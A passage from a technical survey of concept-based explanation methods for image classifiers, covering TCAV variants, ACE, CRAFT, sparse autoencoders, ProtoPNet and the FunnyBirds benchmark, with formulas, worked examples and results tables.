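Nicolson and colleagues recommend that analysts test several layers, check whether related concepts have the expected similarities, and plot which parts of the image a direction depends on. In the melanoma case, the similarity check exposed the bad directions.

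*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) examines the instability caused by the random pictures. It shows that the variance of a concept direction is inversely proportional to the number of random pictures, so ten times as many pictures reduce it to a tenth. The TCAV score often doesn't stabilize in the same way. When a photograph's sensitivity is close to zero, a tiny change in the direction can flip its sign, and the signs for many photographs may flip together. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend averaging the scores from several runs, each with a modest number of random pictures.

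Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the yes-or-no vote with a probability. In one version, each photograph contributes

$$\Phi\left(\frac{S(x)}{\tau(x)}\right),$$

where $\tau(x)$ is the standard error of its sensitivity and $\Phi$ turns the ratio into a probability that the true sensitivity is positive. If $\tau$ is 0.4 for all four zebras in the earlier example, they contribute 1.00, 0.84, 0.31 and 0.98, for an average of 0.78. Now suppose that new random pictures change the third sensitivity from −0.2 to 0.1. The ordinary TCAV score jumps from 0.75 to 1, but the new score rises only to 0.85.

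Schnoor and colleagues also advise using all the pictures to train one direction instead of splitting them among several runs. This suits the smooth vote and doesn't really conflict with the earlier advice to average, which suits the yes-or-no vote. But the smooth vote still doesn't measure effect size. If every gradient were a thousand times smaller, the sensitivities and their standard errors would shrink by the same factor, and the score would stay the same.

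To reduce disagreement between layers, *GCAV* (2025) proposes one global direction for each concept. Before this change, every concept tested scored high for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet. The global directions made the scores much steadier across layers. Steadier scores are easier to report but not necessarily more accurate. If the layers represent different aspects of stripes, forcing them to agree hides those differences.

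Directions that mix concepts are harder to repair. The penalty that Erogullari and colleagues use can push the directions for two correlated concepts apart, but it can't show which of the two the network relies on. Rane and colleagues propose auditing many concepts together, because when a concept is tested alone, its measured importance includes that of any concept correlated with it. This would help with the bird model only if someone had included "head pattern" among the concepts to audit.

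*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) estimates the missing effect size by moving a picture's activations along the concept direction and measuring how much the prediction changes. An analyst could then report that adding "stripes" raises the probability of "zebra" by a certain amount. However, the altered activations may not resemble those of any real photograph, and the direction may still be mislabeled.

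## Parts discovered inside a trained classifier

An analyst who doesn't think of hospital tags won't test for them with TCAV. Other methods collect the network's activations for many photographs and find recurring patterns, which people then name. People can still choose a wrong name, but nobody has to guess in advance what the network might rely on.

### Clustering pieces of photographs

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced the best-known early method of this kind, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE). It explains one class at a time:

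1. Take 50 photographs of the class and cut each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. The large pieces tend to contain objects and the small ones textures.
2. Enlarge each piece to the size of a full photograph, fill the gaps with grey, and record its activations at a late layer.
3. Sort the pieces into 25 clusters by how close their activations are, and keep the 40 pieces nearest the centre of each cluster.
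4. Discard clusters that come from only one or a few photographs, such as many pieces of the same lawn.
5. Use each remaining cluster as the example pictures for a concept, and calculate its TCAV score.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception V3. For police vans, lettering and tyres scored high, but asphalt did not. For basketball, jerseys scored higher than the ball. The researchers inspected 50 training photographs and found a jersey in 48 of them, so jerseys predict the label well, as fingers do for the tench.

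People found the clusters coherent. Thirty participants picked the odd one out of six pictures 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with concepts from a hand-labelled collection. They agreed less about names. When asked to describe a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". ACE can also split what people would call a single concept, as it did when it returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts. It is unclear whether the network treats them differently.

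Ghorbani and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of concepts that is enough for a correct prediction, and the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong. They took 1,000 new photographs, assigned every piece to its nearest concept, and added or removed concepts in order of their TCAV scores. The top five concepts alone preserved about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing them caused errors on more than 80% of the photographs that the network had classified correctly. The researchers tested only one order, so they may have missed a smaller set. Five concepts may also cover much of the object, which would explain some of the errors caused by removing them.

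In another test, they pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. The network classified more than 80% of these pictures correctly for 20 classes, including zebras, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Like BagNet, the network can recognize a class from scattered pieces. But it may still use their arrangement in ordinary photographs, and the test doesn't show which property of a piece matters. A scrap of zebra skin has stripes, but it also has the texture of hair and perhaps patterns too faint for people to see.

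### Describing a crop as a sum of parts

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) objected that ACE puts each piece in only one cluster, although a piece may show both a wheel and a window. They also worried that the grey filling distorts the activations. Their method, also called CRAFT, uses rectangular crops instead. It takes them from photographs that the network assigns to the class, whatever the true label, so that it can explain the network's mistakes as well as its correct classifications.

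CRAFT puts the activations of $n$ crops into a table $A$, with one row per crop and one column per unit. It then looks for two smaller tables, $U$ and $W$, that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW^\top \rVert^2 \quad \text{with } U \ge 0 \text{ and } W \ge 0 .$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ lists how much of every concept a crop contains. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts. Since no entry can be negative, CRAFT describes each crop as a sum of parts that can't cancel one another.

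For the class "chain saw", CRAFT found concepts that looked like the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. It also suggested why a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts resembled dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

Some concepts are hard to name, perhaps because late layers merge the different parts of a class. CRAFT can split such a concept by taking the 10% of crops where it is strongest and repeating the calculation at an earlier layer. In one test, 73 volunteers tried to find the odd one out of five crops. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70% of the time for the original concepts and 75% for the finer ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The other volunteers' success rate rose from 61% to 67%. These figures are well below ACE's 99%, but the two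 tests used different pictures and may not be equally hard.

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. Let $M_i$ be the multiplier for concept $i$, $M_{\sim i}$ the multipliers for all the others, and $Y$ the resulting class score. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\left[\operatorname{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)} .$$

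This is the share of the score's variance that would remain, on average, if all the other concepts stayed fixed. If $Y = 3M_1 + M_2$, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If $Y = M_1 M_2$, so that neither concept has an effect without the other, each index is 4/7, or about 0.57. These add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. Unlike TCAV, the index measures the size of an effect, but not its direction, so a concept that lowers the class score can have the same index as one that raises it.

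Fel and colleagues compared Sobol indices with TCAV scores on more than 100,000 images. They ranked concepts by each measure, then deleted them from the activations, starting with the most important. The class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking. However, this test favours the Sobol index, which itself measures the effect of shrinking concepts towards zero.

Their human study provides more independent evidence. Participants studied a model's predictions together with explanations, then predicted its output for new pictures. The first task was to find a bias in a model that distinguishes huskies from wolves, the second was to learn how a model classifies leaves that non-experts find difficult to classify, and the third was to understand a model's errors on red foxes and kit foxes. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over three sessions.

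| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best heatmap for the task | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

CRAFT made the husky model almost completely predictable. For leaves, it was hardly better than the best heatmap. For foxes, no method helped, and people who saw concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation. This may be because the two kinds of fox have nearly the same parts, so knowing that the model responds to ears and fur doesn't help people predict which fox it will choose.

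### Large dictionaries with few active entries

ACE and CRAFT work on one class at a time. A sparse autoencoder learns a single collection of concepts for everything a layer represents. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained one on the image network of CLIP, a transformer that produces 768 activations for each patch of a photograph. For the activations $x$ of one patch, the autoencoder calculates

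$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The list $f(x)$ has 24,576 entries, 32 times as many as $x$, and $\hat{x}$ is an attempt to rebuild $x$ from them. Training on 100 million patches minimises the loss

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 .$$

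The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second adds up the entries of $f(x)$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Each entry is called a feature, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that it adds to the activations. (Some later classifiers predict the class directly from such features.)

People interpret a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most. One CLIP feature responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Stevens and colleagues looked for a similar feature in DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without captions. The closest one also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most showed lamps. Someone who had looked only at the Brazilian pictures might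 have called it a "Brazil" feature.

### What the three methods have in common

All three methods are forms of dictionary learning: they describe each list of activations as a weighted sum of entries from a learned dictionary. Apart from a constant that the autoencoder adds, they all fit $A \approx UW^\top$, where $W$ is the dictionary and $U$ contains the weights. They differ in which weights they allow.

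| Method | Amounts allowed for each input | Size of dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering in ACE | 1 for one entry, 0 for the rest | up to 25 per class |
| CRAFT | any that are not negative | 25 per class |
| Sparse autoencoder | not negative, and mostly 0 | 24,576 for the whole layer |

Clustering fits this description because it summarises each piece by the centre of its cluster, which is the same as using one dictionary entry once.

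Suppose a wheel produces the activations (4, 0, 1), a window produces (0, 3, 1), and a crop showing both produces (4, 3, 2). If ACE's clusters are centred on the wheel and the window, it assigns the crop to the wheel cluster, which is closer, and does not record the window. CRAFT can describe the crop exactly, as the sum of the wheel and window activations.

A sparse autoencoder could do the same, but its loss may be lower with a single entry for "wheel with window". Stevens and colleagues scale each direction to length 1. The separate wheel and window entries then need amounts of 4.1 and 3.2, a total of 7.3, while the combined entry needs only 5.4 and so lowers the loss if the dictionary has room for it. An autoencoder can therefore merge concepts that often occur together, although it is meant to separate them.

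### Why a complete set of concepts need not be unique

A dictionary can rebuild the activations well and still lose the small differences that decide the class. In 2020, Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed a completeness score that measures how much of a model's accuracy survives when only the concept scores are available. They train a function to turn concept scores back into activations and pass the result through the rest of the network. The score is

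$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{accuracy from the concept scores} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the original model} - \text{chance}},$$

using the function that gives the highest accuracy. If a model with ten equally common classes is 90% accurate and the concept scores allow 82%, completeness is (82 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.9.

Very different sets of concepts can have the same high score. Suppose a layer has two units, and every crop produces (2, 1), (1, 2) or (3, 3). The concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe all of these exactly. So do the concepts (2, 1) and (1, 2), because (3, 3) is their sum. Anyone who knows the amounts for one pair can calculate the amounts for the other, so both pairs preserve all the information and are complete. But a basic part in one description is a mixture in the other, and people might give the parts quite different names.

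Requiring amounts to be non-negative doesn't solve the problem, since both pairs in the example satisfy that rule. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT's solution may not be unique, although their results varied little from run to run. That consistency makes the method more dependable, but an algorithm can return the same answer every time even when other answers fit equally well. Similarly, mixing the units in AlexNet made most of them unreadable but barely changed the network's accuracy.

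### The smallest sets that preserve or change a prediction

Completeness describes a whole set of concepts over a whole collection of pictures, but one can also ask which few concepts are enough for a single picture. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of minimal set, meaning that no smaller part of the set would do. A sufficient set preserves the prediction when the researcher erases any or all of the other listed concepts from the activations. Erasing a contrastive set and nothing else changes the prediction. The concepts in the experiments are 150 to 300 words, which CLIP turns into directions, but the definitions would also work for discovered concepts.

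Suppose a model recognises a police van by its lettering together with either the wheels or the blue light. The minimal sufficient sets are {lettering, wheels} and {lettering, light}. The minimal contrastive sets are {lettering} and {wheels, light}. Every contrastive set must overlap with every sufficient set, because otherwise erasing it would leave a sufficient set intact. One of the algorithms uses this fact to search for both kinds at once. Testing concepts one at a time would wrongly suggest that the wheels and the light don't matter. It would also miss the head pattern and the wing bars in the bird model that accepts either.

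Checking whether $k$ of the $n$ listed concepts are sufficient means testing $2^{n-k}$ combinations of the others. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to one test by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original. They found some evidence for this assumption, but it fails if a concept counts against the class.

Even a single image can have many minimal sets. For photographs that a ResNet-18 correctly classified as cars, one version of the method found an average of 548 sufficient sets per image. For satellite images of lakes that a VGG-19 mistook for pasture, it found more than 10,000. But some sets apply to many images, and in most of the cases studied, ten or fewer were enough to explain every image.

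Some of the most widely shared sets are strange. "Fairy" or "coal" alone was sufficient for CLIP to classify satellite images as "annual crop", and one set for ships contained boat, sausage, wreck and sea. CLIP might use something similar to these concepts, but inaccurate directions or flawed erasure could also explain the results. Erasing one concept can change others, and with one erasure method, the VGG networks often changed their predictions before the researchers had erased anything. Whether a minimal set counts as a cause of the prediction therefore depends on the vocabulary and the erasure method.

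### Switching off blue feathers

Stevens and colleagues intervened on features that their autoencoder had discovered. They added a linear classifier to CLIP's image network to identify the Caltech birds, which it did with 79.9% accuracy. To suppress a feature, they reduced its value, rebuilt the activations and added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to rebuild in the first place. For a feature with value $f_k$ and direction $w_k$, setting the value to zero therefore changes the activations from $x$ to

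$$x' = x - f_k w_k .$$

If they changed nothing, the activations would stay exactly the same, so flaws in the autoencoder can't alter the prediction by themselves.

| Suppressed feature | Original prediction | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| blue feathers | blue jay | Clark's nutcracker |
| yellow feathers | tropical kingbird | gray kingbird |
| black necklace | Canada warbler | Wilson's warbler |
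| red feathers | purple finch | field sparrow |

In each case, the new species resembles the old one but lacks the suppressed feature. In a related experiment that labelled regions of a scene, suppressing DINOv2's "sand" feature turned sandy areas into "earth" or "water" and left the other regions almost unchanged. These results suggest that the features affect the predictions in the expected way. But each result comes from a single chosen picture, so they don't show how often suppression works.

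In a small study, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) tested features inside a network that identified 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma chose eight features by hand, for parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and tested each on the 50 patches that activated it most. Blurring a patch and its neighbours changed the predicted aircraft in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random region of the same size. Suppressing the feature across the whole image never changed the prediction, and it lowered the correct class's score by an average of 0.1, compared with 4.5 for blurring.

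The two interventions remove different things. The blurred region is three patches by three in a seven-by-seven grid, so it can cover 18% of the image and contain many features besides the chosen one. Some of the random regions may also have fallen on sky. The autoencoder found regions that mattered, but little evidence suggests that the eight features mattered individually. They may still have contributed, because the network could have used other evidence when a feature was removed, as the police-van model does when the blue light is missing.

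### Do the features match human labels?

Both suppression studies rely on names that people chose by looking at pictures. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues used the Caltech bird attributes instead in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026). For each attribute, they looked for up to three features that were active in the photographs with that label and inactive in the others. Allowing several features makes sense because an autoencoder may divide "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies.

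A match may still be a coincidence, since features can follow something that merely accompanies the attribute. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to edit one attribute of a bird, such as changing a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matching features responded. They made 2,933 such pairs, and another 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which the second picture lacked one type of object. The score for the bird pairs is

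$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether features for the new attribute are active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the old attribute. Suppose that in 100 pairs the "spotted" features switch on 60 times and off 5 times, and the "plain" features switch off 50 times and on 10 times. The score is 0.55 − (−0.40) = 0.95, out of a possible 2.

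They also ran the test on two random baselines, an untrained autoencoder and random activations. Both scored close to zero, as they should, and were clearly worse at attribute matching. Some established measures failed this check. One measures how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to each other, and it hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from the baselines. Another measures whether pictures with similar activations remain similar after encoding, and it was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for trained ones. High values on these measures are therefore weak evidence that a feature has a meaning.

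Larger dictionaries often made the features less reliable. In one common type of autoencoder, the features matched bird attributes better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but their response to edited photographs peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Other types did not show such a sharp decline. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since the bird autoencoders were trained on only about 6,000 photographs, with one list of activations for each. However, three of the four types also got worse at the largest sizes on everyday scenes. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Their largest had 4,096 features, far fewer than the one Stevens and colleagues used.

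No autoencoder matched the attributes as well as probes trained on the labels, so the activations contain more information about the attributes than the individual features capture. As with Network Dissection, the unmatched features may represent things that nobody labelled. The study didn't test whether a classifier uses the features.

### Turning edited activations back into pictures

Two features can be active in the same places and still mean different things, such as the presence of a pattern and its density. Looking at their strongest examples won't distinguish them. In *From Activation to Intervention* (November 2026), Gu, Beattie and colleagues proposed changing a feature's value and using a second network to turn the edited activations back into a picture. For one feature, the strongest examples showed birds with pale tails, often in flight. When the researchers increased its value,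 the tail in the reconstructed picture became whiter, which suggests that the feature represents colour rather than posture.

To test whether such pictures help, they gave a language model different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for features of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2:

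| Evidence | North American birds | Caltech birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description in words | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Strongest examples | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Strongest and weakest examples | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus edited pictures | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The edited pictures helped on birds and cars, but only by one or two percentage points. Adding the weakest examples helped more. The descriptions in words did worst, which matters because most concept explanations are given in words. On the bird datasets, the descriptions were right only about 60% of the time, so a feature's name is a poor guide to when the feature will be active.

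Gu and colleagues also fed the edited pictures back into the original network. If they had increased a feature, it should have been more active in the new picture. Features of individual patches changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Features of the whole image, which they changed by combining many patch features, did so 87.0% of the time. Some of the failures may come from the network that draws the pictures, but they also suggest that changing a feature's value isn't always the same as changing what the picture shows.

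### Activations that no photograph produces

The activations at a layer depend on each other because they all come from the same picture. Editing one without changing the rest can produce a combination that no picture would produce, and that the later layers were never trained to handle.

Suppose a layer records the strength of a bird's head pattern, $a$, and of its wing bars, $b$, and the two never differ by more than 1 in a real photograph. A unit in the next layer calculates $\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 2)$, and the network adds ten times the result to the score of another species. The unit is therefore always zero for real photographs. If a researcher takes a photograph with $a = b = 6$ and sets $a$ to 0, the unit's value becomes 4, the other species' score rises by 40, and the prediction may change. The researcher would probably conclude that the original prediction depended on the head pattern,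 but the change came from a unit that has no effect on any real photograph.

Gu and colleagues saw signs of this problem. When they moved activations straight along the direction that should have increased a whole-image feature most, the reconstructed pictures became incoherent once the change exceeded about 1% of the activations' overall size, and the feature's response also got worse. When they combined directions from the patch autoencoder instead, the response kept rising until the change reached about 20%. Directions learned from real activations therefore seem safer, at least for small changes.

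Large edits are riskier. To show that one concept out of 300 is sufficient, Canizales and colleagues have to erase the other 299. This probably moves the activations much further from those of any real picture than suppressing blue feathers does. CRAFT's deletion test has the same weakness once it has removed most of the concepts.

Editing the photograph avoids impossible combinations of activations, because the network calculates every activation from an actual picture. But the edited picture may be unlike anything in the training data, as with ACE's pasted pieces. An image generator can also change more than the researcher intended. When Klotz and colleagues rechecked a sample of bird pairs that had passed their automatic filter, they rejected 10.7%.

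## Bird classifiers that compare parts

ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders find parts in an already trained classifier, but it is hard to prove that the classifier relies on them. Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by building a network that computes its class scores from comparisons between parts. The best-known example is ProtoPNet, the kind of network that Rudin recommends for images. Rudin was on the team that introduced it in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018). ProtoPNet is designed to compare patches of a new photograph with patches of training photographs and add up the similarities. Most of the criticism concerns the similarities rather than the addition, which anyone can check.

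### From patches to a species

ProtoPNet starts with the convolutional layers of an ordinary network, such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34. These layers turn a photograph 224 pixels wide into a 7-by-7 grid, with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. A prototype is another list of the same length. Each species has ten prototypes, making 2,000 in total for the 200 species of Caltech birds.

The network measures the distance from prototype $p_j$ to the list $z$ at each position and turns the smallest distance into a similarity score:

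$$s_j = \max_{z} \; \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon} .$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when the match is exact. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.21. A near patch, at a squared distance of 0.02, scores log(1.02/0.0201) = 3.93, and a far patch, at a squared distance of 2, scores log(3/2.0001) = 0.41. If the near and far patches came from the same photograph, only the near patch's score would count.

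In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match for a clay-coloured sparrow's head scored 3.95 and the best match for a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.45. The score of species $c$ is then a weighted sum,

$$S_c = \sum_j w_{cj} \, s_j .$$

At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. Later training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the model classifies mostly by which features are present. For a red-bellied woodpecker, one head prototype scored 6.50 and one wing prototype scored 4.39. With weights of 1, they would together add 10.9 points to the species score.

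Training has three stages:

1. Adjust the network and the prototypes together. Besides penalising wrong answers, the loss pulls at least one patch of every photograph towards a prototype of the right species and pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species.
2. Replace each prototype with the activations of the nearest training patch from its own species. Every prototype now corresponds to a piece of a real photograph, which the explanation can display.
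3. Readjust the weights in the final sum.

Nobody has to label beaks or wings, because the training uses only species labels.

The second stage could change some predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove that it won't change a correct one if the prototypes move only a little and the winning species has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per species, the lead has to exceed 2 × 10 × log 2, or about 13.9 points. The woodpecker's head and wing together contribute less than that, so the guarantee covers only very confident predictions.

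### Accuracy beside ordinary networks

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary versions of the same six networks, using photographs cropped to the bird.

| Base network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

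ProtoPNet was more accurate than the two VGG networks and less accurate than the others, by at most 3.5 percentage points. Adding the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of B-CNN, a strong black-box model of the time. On whole photographs, three ProtoPNets scored 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% separately and 80.8% together, compared with 84.1% for B-CNN.

The combined model is still a sum of similarities, but it has 30 prototypes per species and 6,000 in total. Combining ordinary black-box networks usually improves their accuracy too, so a combination of three would have been a fairer comparison. The single-network results are a better guide to how much accuracy the design loses, and that loss is small.

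### How much of the photograph a patch depends on

To show a prototype, ProtoPNet enlarges its similarity map to the size of the training photograph and draws a rectangle around the highest 5% of values. A reader who sees a rectangle around a sparrow's head will assume the prototype represents the head.

Each position in the grid corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, but its activations depend on a much larger area. In VGG-16, the filters and pooling steps widen the receptive field to 212 pixels, nearly the full width of the photograph. A change to the tail or the branch can therefore alter the similarity score for a "head". ProtoPNet lacks the small receptive fields that prevent this in BagNet. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have the most influence, so the rectangle may often be roughly right, but the design does not ensure this.

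Some prototypes show background instead of a bird. Chen and colleagues noticed that a prototype usually represents background when the training patches nearest to it come from several species, and they remove such prototypes automatically. This filter wouldn't catch a background that appears mostly with one species, such as open sea behind an albatross.

### What "looks like" means to the network

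The similarity score for two patches depends on the distance between two lists of numbers, one for each patch. Training can arrange those lists in any way that helps to separate the species, so two patches can score as similar for a reason that no person would see. The score doesn't show whether the patches match in colour, shape or texture.

In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and others found that compressing an image can change ProtoPNet's similarity scores, even though the image looks much the same to people. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, add that Hoffmann's team also found problems with adversarial examples, and that the team intended its findings as a warning, not as a case against prototype models. ProtoPNet may therefore compare heads partly by the kind of invisible features that Ilyas and colleagues studied.

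Human judgements also differ from these networks' similarity scores on ordinary photographs. In HIVE, a 2022 study by Sunnie Kim, Vikram Ramaswamy and others, nearly 1,000 participants judged explanations from four methods, including ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a related model that compares prototypes one after another in a decision tree. The explanations made people trust even wrong predictions, and did not help them enough to tell right predictions from wrong ones. The study also found a clear gap between the models' similarity scores and human judgements. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example in which ProtoTree gave scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of patches that may look quite different to a person.

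### Repairs to the prototypes

Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 53 papers published between 2019 and 2025 on models of this kind. Many of the proposed fixes reduce the number of prototypes. ProtoPNet has a separate set for each species, even though several species may have the same yellow breast. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes after training, while ProtoPool uses a pool shared between species from the start. PIP-Net penalises the use of many prototypes and can give no answer when none of them matches well.

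Other repairs are meant to make a prototype's meaning clearer. One extension of ProtoPool shows several patches for each prototype, so that readers can look for what the patches share. LucidPPN reports how much of a match is due to colour, but doesn't separate shape from texture. Researchers have tried asking people to remove background prototypes by hand, and have trained a second model on people's preferences to decide which prototypes to keep. To locate the evidence more precisely, Schlinge and colleagues trace each similarity score back through the network to the pixels instead of enlarging the 7-by-7 map.

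These changes make prototypes fewer, easier to interpret or better located. They don't ensure that the network's measure of similarity matches a person's, a problem that Elhadri and colleagues still list as unsolved. Showing more patches may help most. The reader still has to guess what the patches have in common, but is less likely to guess wrong from ten matching patches than from one.

### Birds with removable parts

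One direct test of whether a classifier relies on the beak is to remove the beak and leave the rest of the bird unchanged. This is difficult in a real photograph because covering the beak with a grey patch makes a picture unlike anything in the training data. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids the problem by using cartoon birds rendered with 3D software.

Each bird has a plain body and five parts. The researchers designed 4 beaks, 3 types of eyes, 4 types of feet, 9 tails and 6 types of wings. Of the 2,592 possible combinations, they chose 50 at random as species. They rendered 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures, varying the viewpoint, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds.

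They also removed random parts from the birds in half of the training set. When the remaining parts fitted several species, they counted all of those species as correct. The networks therefore learned to handle birds with missing parts, so if removing a beak lowers a score, the likely reason is that evidence is missing rather than that the picture looks unfamiliar.

Hesse and colleagues convert every explanation into an importance value for each part. For a heatmap, they add up the values inside the part. They then calculate three scores, each between 0 and 1:

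- Completeness is high if the parts marked as important are enough to preserve the prediction, if removing them changes it, and if the explanation doesn't also mark parts that make no difference.
- Correctness is high if the explanation ranks the parts in the same order as their actual effects on the class score.
- Contrastivity is high if explanations for two different species highlight the parts that belong to each.

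Correctness equals $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho$, where $\rho$ is the average rank correlation. Suppose removing the beak, wings, tail, eyes and feet lowers the score by 8, 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. An explanation that swaps the wings and the tail but ranks the other parts correctly has a rank correlation of 0.9 and a correctness of 0.95. A random order has a correctness of 0.5 on average, and the reverse order has a correctness of 0.

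The researchers find these effects by removing one part at a time, so they can miss parts that substitute for each other, such as the head pattern and wing bars in the hypothetical model that accepts either. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking treats the parts as if the model processed each one separately.

### How the explanations scored

The study covered 24 combinations of a model and an explanation method, and these are some of the published results. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap by weighting each unit's map by that unit's influence on the class score. Integrated gradients produces a heatmap by adding up each pixel's influence as the input gradually changes from a blank image to the full picture.

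| Model | Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | its own patch scores | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| ProtoPNet | its own prototypes | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

BagNet had the highest average of the 24, and it classified essentially all of the test birds correctly. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a heatmap describes BagNet well because the model processes different regions more independently. The heatmap method Grad-CAM did well on VGG-16 but badly on ResNet-50, so these scores depend on the network as well as the method.

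ProtoPNet identified 94% of the birds, the lowest accuracy in the study, and had by far the lowest correctness of any method that produced a ranking. Hesse and colleagues also examined 1,000 matches between a patch of a test picture and a prototype. The two patches shared a part, such as a beak, in only 510 of them. Of the test patches, 26.3% touched none of the five parts, although some of these may have fallen on the bird's body, which doesn't count as a part. Another 18.5% contained four or five parts. A patch that large will often share a part with the prototype by chance, so 510 may overstate how often the match makes sense.

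### An unfair score and an error in the code

A correctness of 0.24 means an average rank correlation of −0.52. The ranking of parts in ProtoPNet's explanations would then be much worse than a random order, which is strange for a model that calculates its predictions from the matches it displays.

Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) argued in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* that the comparison was unfair. The FunnyBirds team had kept the detailed maps for the heatmap methods but used rectangles for ProtoPNet, filling each one with its highest similarity value. In one picture, a rectangle covered almost the entire bird and gave the eyes an importance of 333, while the underlying similarity map gave them 0. Opłatek's team proposed adding up the similarity maps instead, each multiplied by its prototype's weight.

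The FunnyBirds team released its code for ProtoPNet only after Opłatek's team had submitted their paper. Opłatek's team then found a serious error in the code, corrected it, and recalculated the scores for the same model.

| ProtoPNet | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Corrected code, rectangles | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Corrected code, similarity maps | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

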